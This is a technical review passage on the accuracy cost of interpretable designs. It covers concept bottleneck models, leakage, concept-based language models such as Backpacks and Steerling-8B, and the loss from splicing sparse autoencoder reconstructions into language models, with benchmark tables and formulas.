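Concept embeddings did worse on a different test. The researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured the change in the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A linear classifier that used only the displayed scores identified the species correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the full model, so some of the full model's accuracy came from information the scores don't show.

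Saralajew and colleagues don't regard all leakage as a fault. If the concept list is incomplete, some extra information may be necessary for good accuracy. They object to crediting the concepts with accuracy that comes from elsewhere.

### Do stronger backbones narrow the gap?

Recent results are encouraging but don't settle the question. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts without human labels and compares the resulting bottleneck with its opaque teacher model. The bottleneck matched its teacher on most of six image datasets, came within two points on the other two, Dogs-10 and ISIC-7, and beat it on a flower dataset. But some of these datasets have ten classes or fewer, and a short list of concepts can separate ten classes much more easily than ImageNet's thousand. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes a loss of accuracy as common.

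Better backbones make concept bottleneck models more accurate. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), replacing a ResNet-18 backbone with the larger Inception network raised bird classification accuracy from 68.3% to 70.8%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 95%. But a better backbone narrows the accuracy gap with an unconstrained model only if that model gains less from the same change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the choice between ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-34 shifted the results of all their models by similar amounts, including the one without concepts. Both ResNets are small and old by current standards.

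In principle, a stronger backbone could either widen or narrow the accuracy gap between the bottleneck and the unconstrained model. It recognizes concepts more reliably, which helps when the concept list is complete, but it can't raise the maximum accuracy that an incomplete list allows. In the task with faces, a model with yes-or-no scores could predict at most 64 of the 256 classes, so its maximum accuracy would be 25% if all classes were equally common. The unconstrained model reached only 26.8%, which made the gap look small. If a better backbone raised the unconstrained model to 80%, the gap would be at least 55 points. A stronger backbone may also put more information about the class into soft scores, which would narrow the gap through leakage rather than better concepts.

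### The cost of labels

A standard bottleneck needs a label for every concept in every training image. CUB has 312 concepts and 11,788 photographs, so it needs about 3.7 million labels. Koh and colleagues point out that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new X-ray may be expensive but a doctor already looking at one can add a few notes with little extra work. Their knee model needed only a quarter of the images, but each image needed eleven labels instead of one, so it needed 2.75 times as many labels in total.

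Converting a trained network into a concept bottleneck takes far fewer concept annotations than training a standard bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images per concept, and in most of their experiments these images came from a different dataset. In bird classification, a standard bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

Language models can generate the list of concepts very cheaply. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) reports that generating candidate concepts with GPT-3 costs about 20 cents per class, or $200 for all of ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues built each of their label-free models in at most 20 hours on a single GPU. But people still have to check whether the neurons respond to the concepts they are named after, and on a specialized subject that may require an expert. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that CLIP is less reliable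 for medical concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. Automatic labeling is therefore least reliable for the concepts that are most expensive to have people label.

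## Concept bottlenecks in language models

A few hundred named concepts cover many of the differences among the 200 species a bird classifier chooses from. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every position in the text, and concepts that people can name determine few of those choices.

Suppose a model is writing about the first moon landing, and its active concepts are "space exploration", "20th-century history" and "neutral tone". After "Armstrong stepped onto", the next word should be "the". After "Armstrong stepped onto the", it should be something like "moon" or "surface". The three concepts are the same at both positions, so a model that predicted words only from them would assign the same probabilities at both. It could learn that "moon" is common in such passages, but not where the word belongs.

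A designer could include concepts for grammar, such as "a noun comes next", but a language model must also repeat names, continue quotations and copy phone numbers digit by digit. No list of reasonable length has a concept for each of these. Information missing from the list either doesn't reach the output, which raises the model's loss, or reaches it through a path that bypasses the concepts. Developers of text generators have usually included such a path, so their models' performance is hard to interpret without a measure of how much each prediction depends on it.

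### Classifying text with named concepts

A text classifier has an easier task because it gives each text one label from a short list. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) presents CB-LLMs, which classify text through a layer of named concepts. An earlier method had to query GPT-4 several times per text, which limited it to about 250 texts per dataset, while CB-LLMs work on datasets of more than 500,000 texts. But CB-LLMs remain specific to one task and depend on another language model to write the concepts, as *Concept Layers* (2025) points out.

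*Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) presents a classifier that a regulator could check. It reads descriptions of car accidents and decides whether the insured driver is liable, partly liable or not liable. Insurers may base this decision on facts such as running a red light, but not on a driver's nationality. The classifier therefore uses eight permitted concepts, such as "the other driver took no defensive action".

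The researchers built a prototype for each concept by averaging the model's representations of sentences that people had labeled with that concept. The classifier compares every sentence in a new description with each prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each concept. An expert decided in advance whether each concept should count for or against each verdict, and training could change only how much it counted.

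The table compares this design with the original BERT model and with versions that learned their own prototypes. Concept accuracy is the share of labeled sentences for which the correct concept scored highest. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Insurance accuracy | Insurance concept accuracy | Beer review accuracy | Beer review concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 68.7 | | 84.2 | |
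| Learned prototypes, sentences read separately | 63.3 | 7.3 | 80.1 | 8.8 |
| Human concepts, sentences read separately | 60.8 | 45.9 | 77.4 | 44.3 |
| Human concepts, sentences read in context | 64.5 | 17.3 | 85.1 | 20.4 |

Kenny and Shah report an average drop of 7.34 percentage points from the first row to the third. Nearly two-thirds of the drop appears in the second row, which has no human concepts, so most of it seems to come from reading each sentence in isolation. On the insurance data, learned prototypes with sentences in context reached 69.0%, slightly above the original model. Human concepts and the expert's fixed signs account for the remaining drop of about 2.6 points.

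Reading sentences in context recovers much of the accuracy, and all of it on beer reviews, but concept accuracy falls by more than half. In context, the representation of one sentence can include information from the rest of the text, which may leak through the concept scores. In the paper's text, the 85.1% is attributed to learned prototypes, but the results table lists it under human concepts. The prototypes also use representations that BERT had learned for the original task. Training everything together might reduce the drop, although the researchers' first attempts failed.

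### Generating text with side channels and word senses

CB-LLMs can also generate text. According to Gao, Meng and colleagues, the generator has a second pathway alongside the bottleneck, with no named concepts. Adversarial training removes information about the named concepts from this pathway. A separate network is trained to detect the concepts there, and the model is trained to make it fail. This keeps the model from bypassing a concept such as "negative sentiment", but any other information can still pass through the second pathway.

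*Backpack Language Models* (2023) introduces a model that gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed set of sense vectors, which can come to represent different meanings of the word during training. At each position, a transformer assigns a nonnegative weight to every sense vector of every word so far, and the model predicts the next word from the weighted sum. A person can inspect a sense vector or edit it to change the word's effect wherever the word appears. But nobody names or defines the senses in advance, and the transformer that sets the weights is as opaque as any other.

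A Backpack needs several senses per word to predict text well. Small Backpacks trained on a short schedule had a perplexity of 38.6 with one sense per word, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Going from one sense to 64 therefore lowered the loss by 0.47 nats.

A Backpack performs about as well as a transformer the same size as the network that chooses its weights, but this comparison doesn't count the parameters in the Backpack's sense vectors. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) counts them by comparing a 14-layer transformer with an eight-layer Backpack, each with about 70 million parameters in total. The transformer reached a perplexity of 21.09 and the Backpack 24.60, a gap in loss of 0.15 nats. Allowing negative weights, which let one sense cancel another, reduced the gap to 0.11 nats, so the nonnegativity constraint accounted for nearly a third of the original gap. Each figure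 comes from a single training run on a fairly small collection of Wikipedia articles.

### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. The model trains by filling in randomly hidden tokens, and it writes by filling in blocks of up to 64 tokens. Guide Labs chose this design partly for interpretability. Because the model has learned to handle hidden tokens, researchers can measure a word's influence by hiding it.

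For each token, the transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would pass h straight to the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Steerling-8B first divides it into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

- **Known concepts (k).** A small network gives each of 33,732 labeled concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has its own vector of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each vector by its concept's activation and adds up the results.
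- **Unknown concepts (u).** The model does the same with 101,196 further concepts, which it learns without labels.
- **Residual (r).** This is whatever remains after subtracting k and u from h.

The output layer is linear, so the score of any token y is the sum of three separate contributions:

score of y = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + r·W(y),

where W(y) is the list of output weights for that token. If "pasta" has a score of 8, for example, 2 might come from known concepts such as "Italian cooking", 5 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. The first two contributions break down further into one exact number per concept.

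The residual is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts, so the three parts always add up to h. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the split, and the concept list does not restrict what can reach the output. The constraint acts only during training, which encourages the model to rely on the concepts.

The labels say which concepts occur in a passage of about 150 tokens, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the activations within a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If a passage had three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the probability would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. One penalty pushes this probability towards the label, a second trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the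 same information. Training also randomly removes the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in a shorter final stage, so that the model cannot depend on it entirely.

To limit leakage, training replaces the model's own concept activations with the correct labels, always at first and later half the time. In a smaller test model, letting the rate fall to zero instead of half had no visible effect on performance, but the concepts' vectors matched their names much less well. An automatic judge rated the match at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the rate stayed at half.

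The concept module adds about 4% to the parameter count and, by Guide Labs' formula for training FLOPs, a similar share to the compute per token. In the final stage, the model also learned to use at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, so explaining one score means considering at most 160 concepts plus the residual.

### Removing the residual

Without the residual, the output layer receives only k + u, so every prediction has to go through a concept. Guide Labs tested this strict version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on roughly 30 billion tokens. Its loss stayed higher than that of the version with a residual throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short description, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Random guessing would score 25%, so the strict version lost nearly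 half of the model's advantage over chance. Its MMLU scores were also lower and less stable.

Guide Labs calls this a "large, persistent capability penalty" and kept the residual, partly because nobody knew how the penalty would change in a larger model. The company sells interpretable models and would benefit from a small penalty, so this result is more credible than a favourable one from the same source. But Guide Labs reports the gap in loss only as a pair of curves, so converting it to a compute penalty would be guesswork.

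Six months earlier, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a design with no residual. They reported that it worked "without sacrificing performance" and that average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without the concept module.

A change to the unknown concepts might explain part of the difference. Storing a full vector for each of 100,000 unknown concepts takes a lot of memory, so the later design builds them all from 256 shared directions. The test model's hidden state has 2,304 numbers, so the unknown concepts could cover only about a ninth of its dimensions. This had no effect on performance while the residual supplied the rest, but without the residual the model could not make up for the restriction. Some of the measured penalty may come from saving memory rather than from requiring concepts.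 Guide Labs did not test the strict version with full vectors.

However, full vectors would weaken the constraint. With far more unknown concepts than dimensions, u could reproduce almost any hidden state, much as a large enough layer of random concepts can reproduce an image classifier. Even the strict version is therefore a limited constraint, because every prediction must pass through concepts but most of them have no human label. A version restricted to the 33,732 known concepts would be a much harder test.

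### How much the concepts contribute

In the finished Steerling-8B, concepts account for about 88% of the output. To calculate this share, Guide Labs takes the absolute values of the three contributions to a token's score and divides the sum of the two from concepts by the total. In the "pasta" example, the result is (2 + 5)/(2 + 5 + 1), or 87.5%.

The 88% figure counts known and unknown concepts equally, so it shows how little of a prediction goes through the residual but doesn't measure how much of the prediction a person can read in words. In the example, named concepts supply only a quarter of the score.

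A small residual can also change which token the model predicts. Suppose "pasta" gets 7 from concepts and 1 from the residual, while "rice" gets 7.5 from concepts and nothing from the residual. The model predicts "pasta", but it would predict "rice" without the residual, even though the residual is only an eighth of the score of "pasta". A more informative test would remove the residual from the finished model and report how often the predicted token changes and how much the loss rises.

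Steering gives some evidence about whether the concepts control the output. Researchers add a concept's vector to the hidden states and check whether the text moves towards that concept. Near the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered towards them. The concept module alone had not made these concepts responsive, so Guide Labs trained the model to respond to steering. This took only 1.6 billion tokens in total, about 0.1% of all the model's training. In a trial of this step, benchmark scores hardly changed. For example, MMLU rose from 37.0% to 38.4%, and GSM8K fell from 43.1% to 41.5%.

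### Benchmark results

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven tests of common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics. The table adds an average that excludes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training compute is shown relative to Steerling-8B's.

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
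| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B's scores show that a model with a concept module can be useful, and it reached them with less compute than any other model in the comparison. Guide Labs concludes that the interpretable architecture "does not come at the cost of capability", but the comparison can't isolate the module's effect on capability because it includes no matched baseline without concepts.

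Training data alone can produce differences as large as those in the table. Before the final stage, Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K. Guide Labs then trained copies of it, all with the same concept module, on 10 billion more tokens from different sources. The copy trained mostly on mathematics and web text scored 44.1%, and the one trained only on code scored 8.6%. Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that test, it trails both by one to two points.

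Some of the model's weaknesses are also unrelated to concepts. During the main run, the program hid more and more tokens, until the model had too little text left to work with. Its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak before recovering in the final stage. An otherwise identical model without concepts would have had the same problem, but LLaMA3 did not.

Of the six models, LLaDA is the most similar to Steerling-8B because it is also a diffusion model, but it used about twice the compute. Its average score is ten points higher. It matches Steerling-8B on HellaSwag and is slightly worse on two other tests, but it is far better on general knowledge and mathematics. A difference in training data would explain this pattern at least as well as an effect of the concept module. The test procedures may also differ, since Guide Labs took most of the other models' scores from their developers'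 reports.

A fair test would need two baselines. Comparison with a diffusion model trained on the same data without the concept module would isolate any performance lost to the module. Comparison with an ordinary model that predicts one token at a time would measure the loss from the whole design, because Guide Labs chose diffusion partly to make the model easier to interpret. The company did train both kinds of model at smaller sizes, with and without the module, to fit scaling laws.

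### The cost of annotating a trillion tokens

Unlike an ordinary language model, Steerling-8B also needed concept labels for its training text. Existing lists of concepts were too narrow. The concepts for CB-LLMs, for example, came from tasks such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Guide Labs built an automated system called Atlas to create a broader list and label the text with it.

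A language model with 24 billion parameters first gave each of 44 million short passages 10 to 15 tags. This produced 14 million different tags, which Atlas grouped into 80,000 clusters by meaning. It discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, used the language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs then trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to assign these concepts and ran it on 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

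At two FLOPs per parameter per token, this last step needed roughly 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 2.4% of the 7.6 × 10^22 used to train Steerling-8B. The training run took 161,000 hours of A100 chip time, so at the same efficiency this step would take around 4,000 hours. The 24-billion-parameter model needed at least another 3 × 10^20 FLOPs to read its passages, and more to write the tags and check the results. In total, the annotation probably required no more than several percent of the compute used for training. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the annotation would need the same amount of compute.

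Labels made this way are imprecise. An automatic judge rated how well the assigned concepts fitted new passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. The average was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived directly from the larger model's tags. Guide Labs also showed people the words most typical of 100 concepts and asked them to name each concept. People judged the word list recognizable in 55% of their answers and incoherent in 17%. Other participants compared names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. They rated the names from Atlas at 3.98 out of 5 and those written by people at 3.50.

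## The loss from replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions

Any performance loss from Steerling-8B's concept module affects everyone who uses the model. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a finished model without changing that model, so reading the SAE's units while the original model writes the answers doesn't reduce accuracy. The loss affects anyone who runs the model on the reconstructed activations or uses them to explain its behaviour. The drop in performance when the reconstruction replaces the original activations shows how much predictive ability the reconstruction leaves out.

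### Measuring the splice cost

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define their SAE with two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the list of activations for one token, and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc gives each unit in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps only the k highest. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the k kept units' directions, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus the offset. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂.

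To measure how much the replacement increases the loss, a researcher runs the model on the same text twice, once unchanged and once with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation x at one layer for every token, and compares the two losses.

A small loss from replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions doesn't guarantee that the SAE is useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own unit. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active unit but explain nothing. The loss is therefore hard to judge without knowing the number of active units and the size of the dictionary.

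### Loss recovered and the GPT-4 result

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. Training took 40 billion tokens. They then calculated the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zeroed − L_spliced)/(L_zeroed − L_intact).

The result was 98.2%, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

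Reconstructions can have a high percentage of loss recovered and still be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a loss of 2 nats when intact and 11 nats when one layer's activations are zeroed. If the loss recovered is 98.2%, the reconstructions raise the loss by 1.8% of the 9-nat difference, or 0.16 nats. With the Chinchilla values, getting from 2.16 nats back to 2 takes about 15 times the compute, which is the same order of magnitude as the tenfold gap for GPT-4.

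Zeroing the residual stream is an easy baseline to beat because it removes nearly all the information the model has computed about the text. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.5 nats, only slightly higher than the zeroed model's loss in the example. Gao and colleagues warn that even a very poor reconstruction can score highly against this baseline.

The score also depends on which activations the researcher replaces. If they are the output of a single MLP layer, the residual stream still carries everything else past that layer, and zeroing them might raise the loss by only 0.5 nats. Reconstructions that raise the loss by the same 0.16 nats would then score 68%.

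Researchers still use zeroing as the baseline for their scores, including Brzozowski and Chung (2026) in *Aligned Training* and Mendoza-Smith (2026) in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Mendoza-Smith saves storage by letting each unit write to only a few entries of the residual stream. On Qwen2.5-3B, seven entries per unit reduced the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293 and kept 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary SAE. If the SAE in the invented example kept 84% of its 98.2% score, it would recover 82.5%. The remaining 17.5% of the 9-nat difference is nearly 1.6 nats, enough added loss that the model would hardly resemble the original.

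### Splice costs in nine models

Published losses from replacing activations with SAE reconstructions are hard to compare because the SAEs differ in width, sparsity and training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used one recipe for several model families. Each SAE was trained on the residual stream after a middle layer, with 64 active units and a dictionary four times as wide as the stream. The table gives losses in nats on Wikipedia text. The corrected SAEs leave out one dominant direction in the activations.

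| Model | Loss of intact model | Splice cost, standard SAE | Splice cost, corrected SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
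| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

Among the four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, the standard splice increases loss by 0.080 to 0.238 nats. The increase doesn't follow a steady trend with size even among the Pythia models, which share a design and training data. It falls from 0.176 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.108 at 1.4 billion, then more than doubles at 6.9 billion.

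Reconstruction error alone doesn't explain the jump. Outside the dominant direction, the SAE for Pythia-6.9B leaves 28% of the variance unexplained and the one for Llama-3.1-8B leaves 26%, but the performance loss from splicing in the reconstructions is 2.7 times as high for Pythia. Errors of similar size can evidently reduce performance by very different amounts, depending on how the later layers use the activations.

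The recipe's limit of 64 active units is also relatively much stricter for larger models, because the residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B.

Delisle and Tan also used a small training set of 5 million tokens, from which they sampled repeatedly. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) reports that SAE training typically uses 250 million to 5 billion tokens. More data might reduce all of these losses, perhaps most for the larger models, whose SAEs have up to 16,384 units to train instead of 2,048.

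Each estimate of the loss from replacing activations comes from one middle layer, one random seed and 256 short sequences, or about 18,000 predictions. The seed may matter less than the other limits, since reconstruction error varied between seeds by only about 0.2% in GPT-2, though by nearly 3% in Qwen. We can conclude little from differences as small as the 0.6% reduction for Pythia-70M.

### How 99.96% of the variance can leave a third unexplained

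Qwen's large improvement comes from how a few very large activations distort SAE training. In many language models, early layers write enormous values into a few entries of the residual stream at certain tokens, often the first one. Attention heads in later layers then concentrate on those tokens. These massive activations are so much larger than the rest that most of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

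In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds 99.888% of the variance. Delisle and Tan call the remaining 0.112% the content variance. Their standard SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost exactly but misses 33% of the content variance. Because the missed part is only 0.037% of the total, the SAE still explains 99.96% of the variance.

In general, if w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds that direction well,

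share of content unexplained ≈ share of total unexplained/(1 − w).

The content error is about 890 times the reported error for Qwen, but only 3.3 times for Gemma-2-9B, where w is 69%.

The dominant direction also uses up the SAEs' limited number of active units. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active units in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen represented features that partly point along this direction. In Qwen, about 27 units did so even at ordinary tokens.

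Delisle and Tan's correction removes the dominant direction from the activations before they enter the SAE and adds it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. This reduced the unexplained share of Qwen's content from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. The corrected SAE receives one extra number per token, but that isn't why it works better, since a version with 63 active units plus the copied number kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction.

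However, the model still uses the copied number, and no SAE unit explains it. When the researchers replaced this number with its average value in the original Qwen model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. The corrected increase in loss from splicing in the SAE therefore measures only what is missing from the rest of the activation, and a complete explanation must still account for the dominant direction.

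Massive activations also make explanations less reliable. Researchers often rank SAE units by how much the loss rises when they remove each one. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 units, depending on the model, had no close match in an SAE trained with a different seed, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 randomly chosen units. Several units can combine in many ways to build the same direction, and each training run produced a different combination.

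In GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective raised the share of top units that recurred in another run from 6% to 95%, while changing reconstruction error and the number of active units by less than 1%. Two SAEs with nearly equal error can therefore differ greatly in how many of their most important units are reproducible.

The problem affects some public SAE collections more than others. The median ratio of content error to total error was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. However, Qwen Scope's developers had excluded extreme activations from training, and when Delisle and Tan excluded about 0.8% of activations at the layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Much of the apparent difference between collections therefore depends on how their developers and evaluators treat a small number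 of tokens.

### What a larger dictionary can fix

An SAE can reconstruct activations better if it has more units to choose from or may use more of them at once. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs, where n is the number of units and k the number active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always giving the average activation. The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n. The table shows the formula's predictions.

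| Active units | 131,000 units in total | 16 million units | Unlimited units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The last column is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a wider dictionary alone can't remove the error. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum of directions doesn't capture.

An SAE's reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits this error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a nonlinear part that it can't. In tests on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both parts contributed to the rise in cross-entropy roughly in proportion to their size.

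Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active units on a series of language models that share GPT-4's design. On larger models, the SAEs needed more total units to reach the same error, and adding units reduced the error more slowly.

A wider dictionary needs more compute per token and more training tokens. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of units in the dictionary. If compute per token grows in proportion to n, doubling the dictionary multiplies total compute by 2^1.65, or about 3.1. Many of the added units may also stop activating. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of units did so in some of the SAEs, although better initialization and an extra training objective reduced this to 7% in the largest one.

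### Replacing several layers at once

The increase in loss from splicing in an SAE at one layer is of limited use for tracing a computation through the whole network, which requires reconstructions at many layers. The errors compound across these layers. The second SAE receives activations that the first has already distorted, which differ from the activations it was trained on, and its output is even more distorted.

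In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted several SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, each with 131,072 units, of which 50 were active. The model's loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs, almost 10 with five, and 7.83 with seven. With five, the model did worse than it would have by predicting every token from its overall frequency alone. The loss may have been lower with seven than with five because the two sets covered different layers.

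Researchers who trace circuits often avoid this collapse by adding an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the true activation and its reconstruction. The model then runs exactly as it did before, but only because the error terms, much like the residual in Steerling-8B, restore information that no unit describes. This makes the circuit less interpretable.

Transcoders are designed for this kind of tracing. An SAE reconstructs activations from those same activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single unit can represent a step that the original model spreads over many layers.

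In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for all 36 MLP layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active units per token. When they allowed ten units in every layer, the transcoder left 27.6% of the variance unexplained on average, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then let all the layers share the 360 units. The layers that were hardest to reconstruct gained units, with about 14 in layer 16, while the last layer kept fewer than one on average.

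This allocation lowered the average unexplained variance only to 27.1%. Layers 15 to 19 improved by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, while the last nine layers got worse. Better allocation seems to solve only a small part of the problem. These percentages can't be converted into nats, since equal reconstruction errors can have very different effects on a model's predictions.

### Reducing the loss with further training

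Squared error weights errors in every part of an activation equally, although some parts affect the model's predictions much more than others. End-to-end training addresses this by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction and adjusting the SAE to preserve the output. The usual measure of the change in output is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives every token the same probability with the reconstruction as with the original activation.

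End-to-end training takes far more compute than ordinary SAE training. Ordinary training can save a layer's activations once, shuffle them and use them for many SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the whole model, with and without the SAE, and then pass the error back through it. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, computing the activations and gradients could take up to 48 times as much compute.

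Karvonen's cheaper method uses squared error for most of the training and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ × (squared error + α × KL divergence), where α = squared error/KL divergence.

The program recalculates α for each batch so that both terms have equal weight. This short final stage reduced the loss added by replacing activations with reconstructions by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active units, but did worse with 20.

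Chen and colleagues keep the SAE fixed and adapt the language model to it. They use LoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to the model's weight matrices, and train only these corrections to make the model's output with the SAE inserted match the original output. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30–55% of the increase in loss caused by inserting SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Correcting only the layer right after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from correcting all the later layers.

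The two repairs seem to fix mostly the same error. When Karvonen combined several such methods, they did hardly better than one alone. A very small correction to the SAE itself also gave more than half the benefit of the full final stage. A sizeable part of the usual loss from splicing in an SAE therefore comes from training on squared error and is easy to remove. But at least half of the loss remained after Karvonen's repair, and that part may be much harder to avoid with the same number of active units.

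Adapting the model also reduced the loss when Chen and colleagues inserted several SAEs, from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven. The adapted model with three SAEs had a lower loss than the unadapted model with one.

They also measured accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag with an SAE inserted. All figures in the table are percentages, with standard errors of about half a point or less.

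| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, SAE | MMLU, SAE and adapted | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, SAE | HellaSwag, SAE and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

On MMLU, the SAE lowered the 9B model's accuracy by 5.8 points, or about 13% of its lead over random guessing. The 27B model lost only 1.2 points on MMLU but lost more than the other two models on HellaSwag. Adaptation recovered between a quarter and nearly half of the lost accuracy.

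Adapting the model also gives up the main advantage of an SAE, which is that the original model stays unchanged. The adapted model performs about as well as the original when it runs without the SAE, with MMLU scores of 50.0%, 68.8% and 72.7% for the three sizes. But an explanation of the adapted model may not apply to the original, which is the one people use. Karvonen's method avoids this problem because it changes only the SAE.

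Training on the model's output also carries the risk that an SAE will preserve the output but change the computation that produces it, since different activations can lead to the same prediction. Karvonen keeps the squared error in the objective partly for this reason. Chen and colleagues tested for the problem and found that their adapted model's activations were slightly closer to the original's than those of the unadapted model with the SAE.

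A smaller loss from replacing activations doesn't always come with more useful units. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen's final stage made single units in ReLU-based SAEs better at detecting known concepts. But the same SAEs did worse on a test that removes units to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue.

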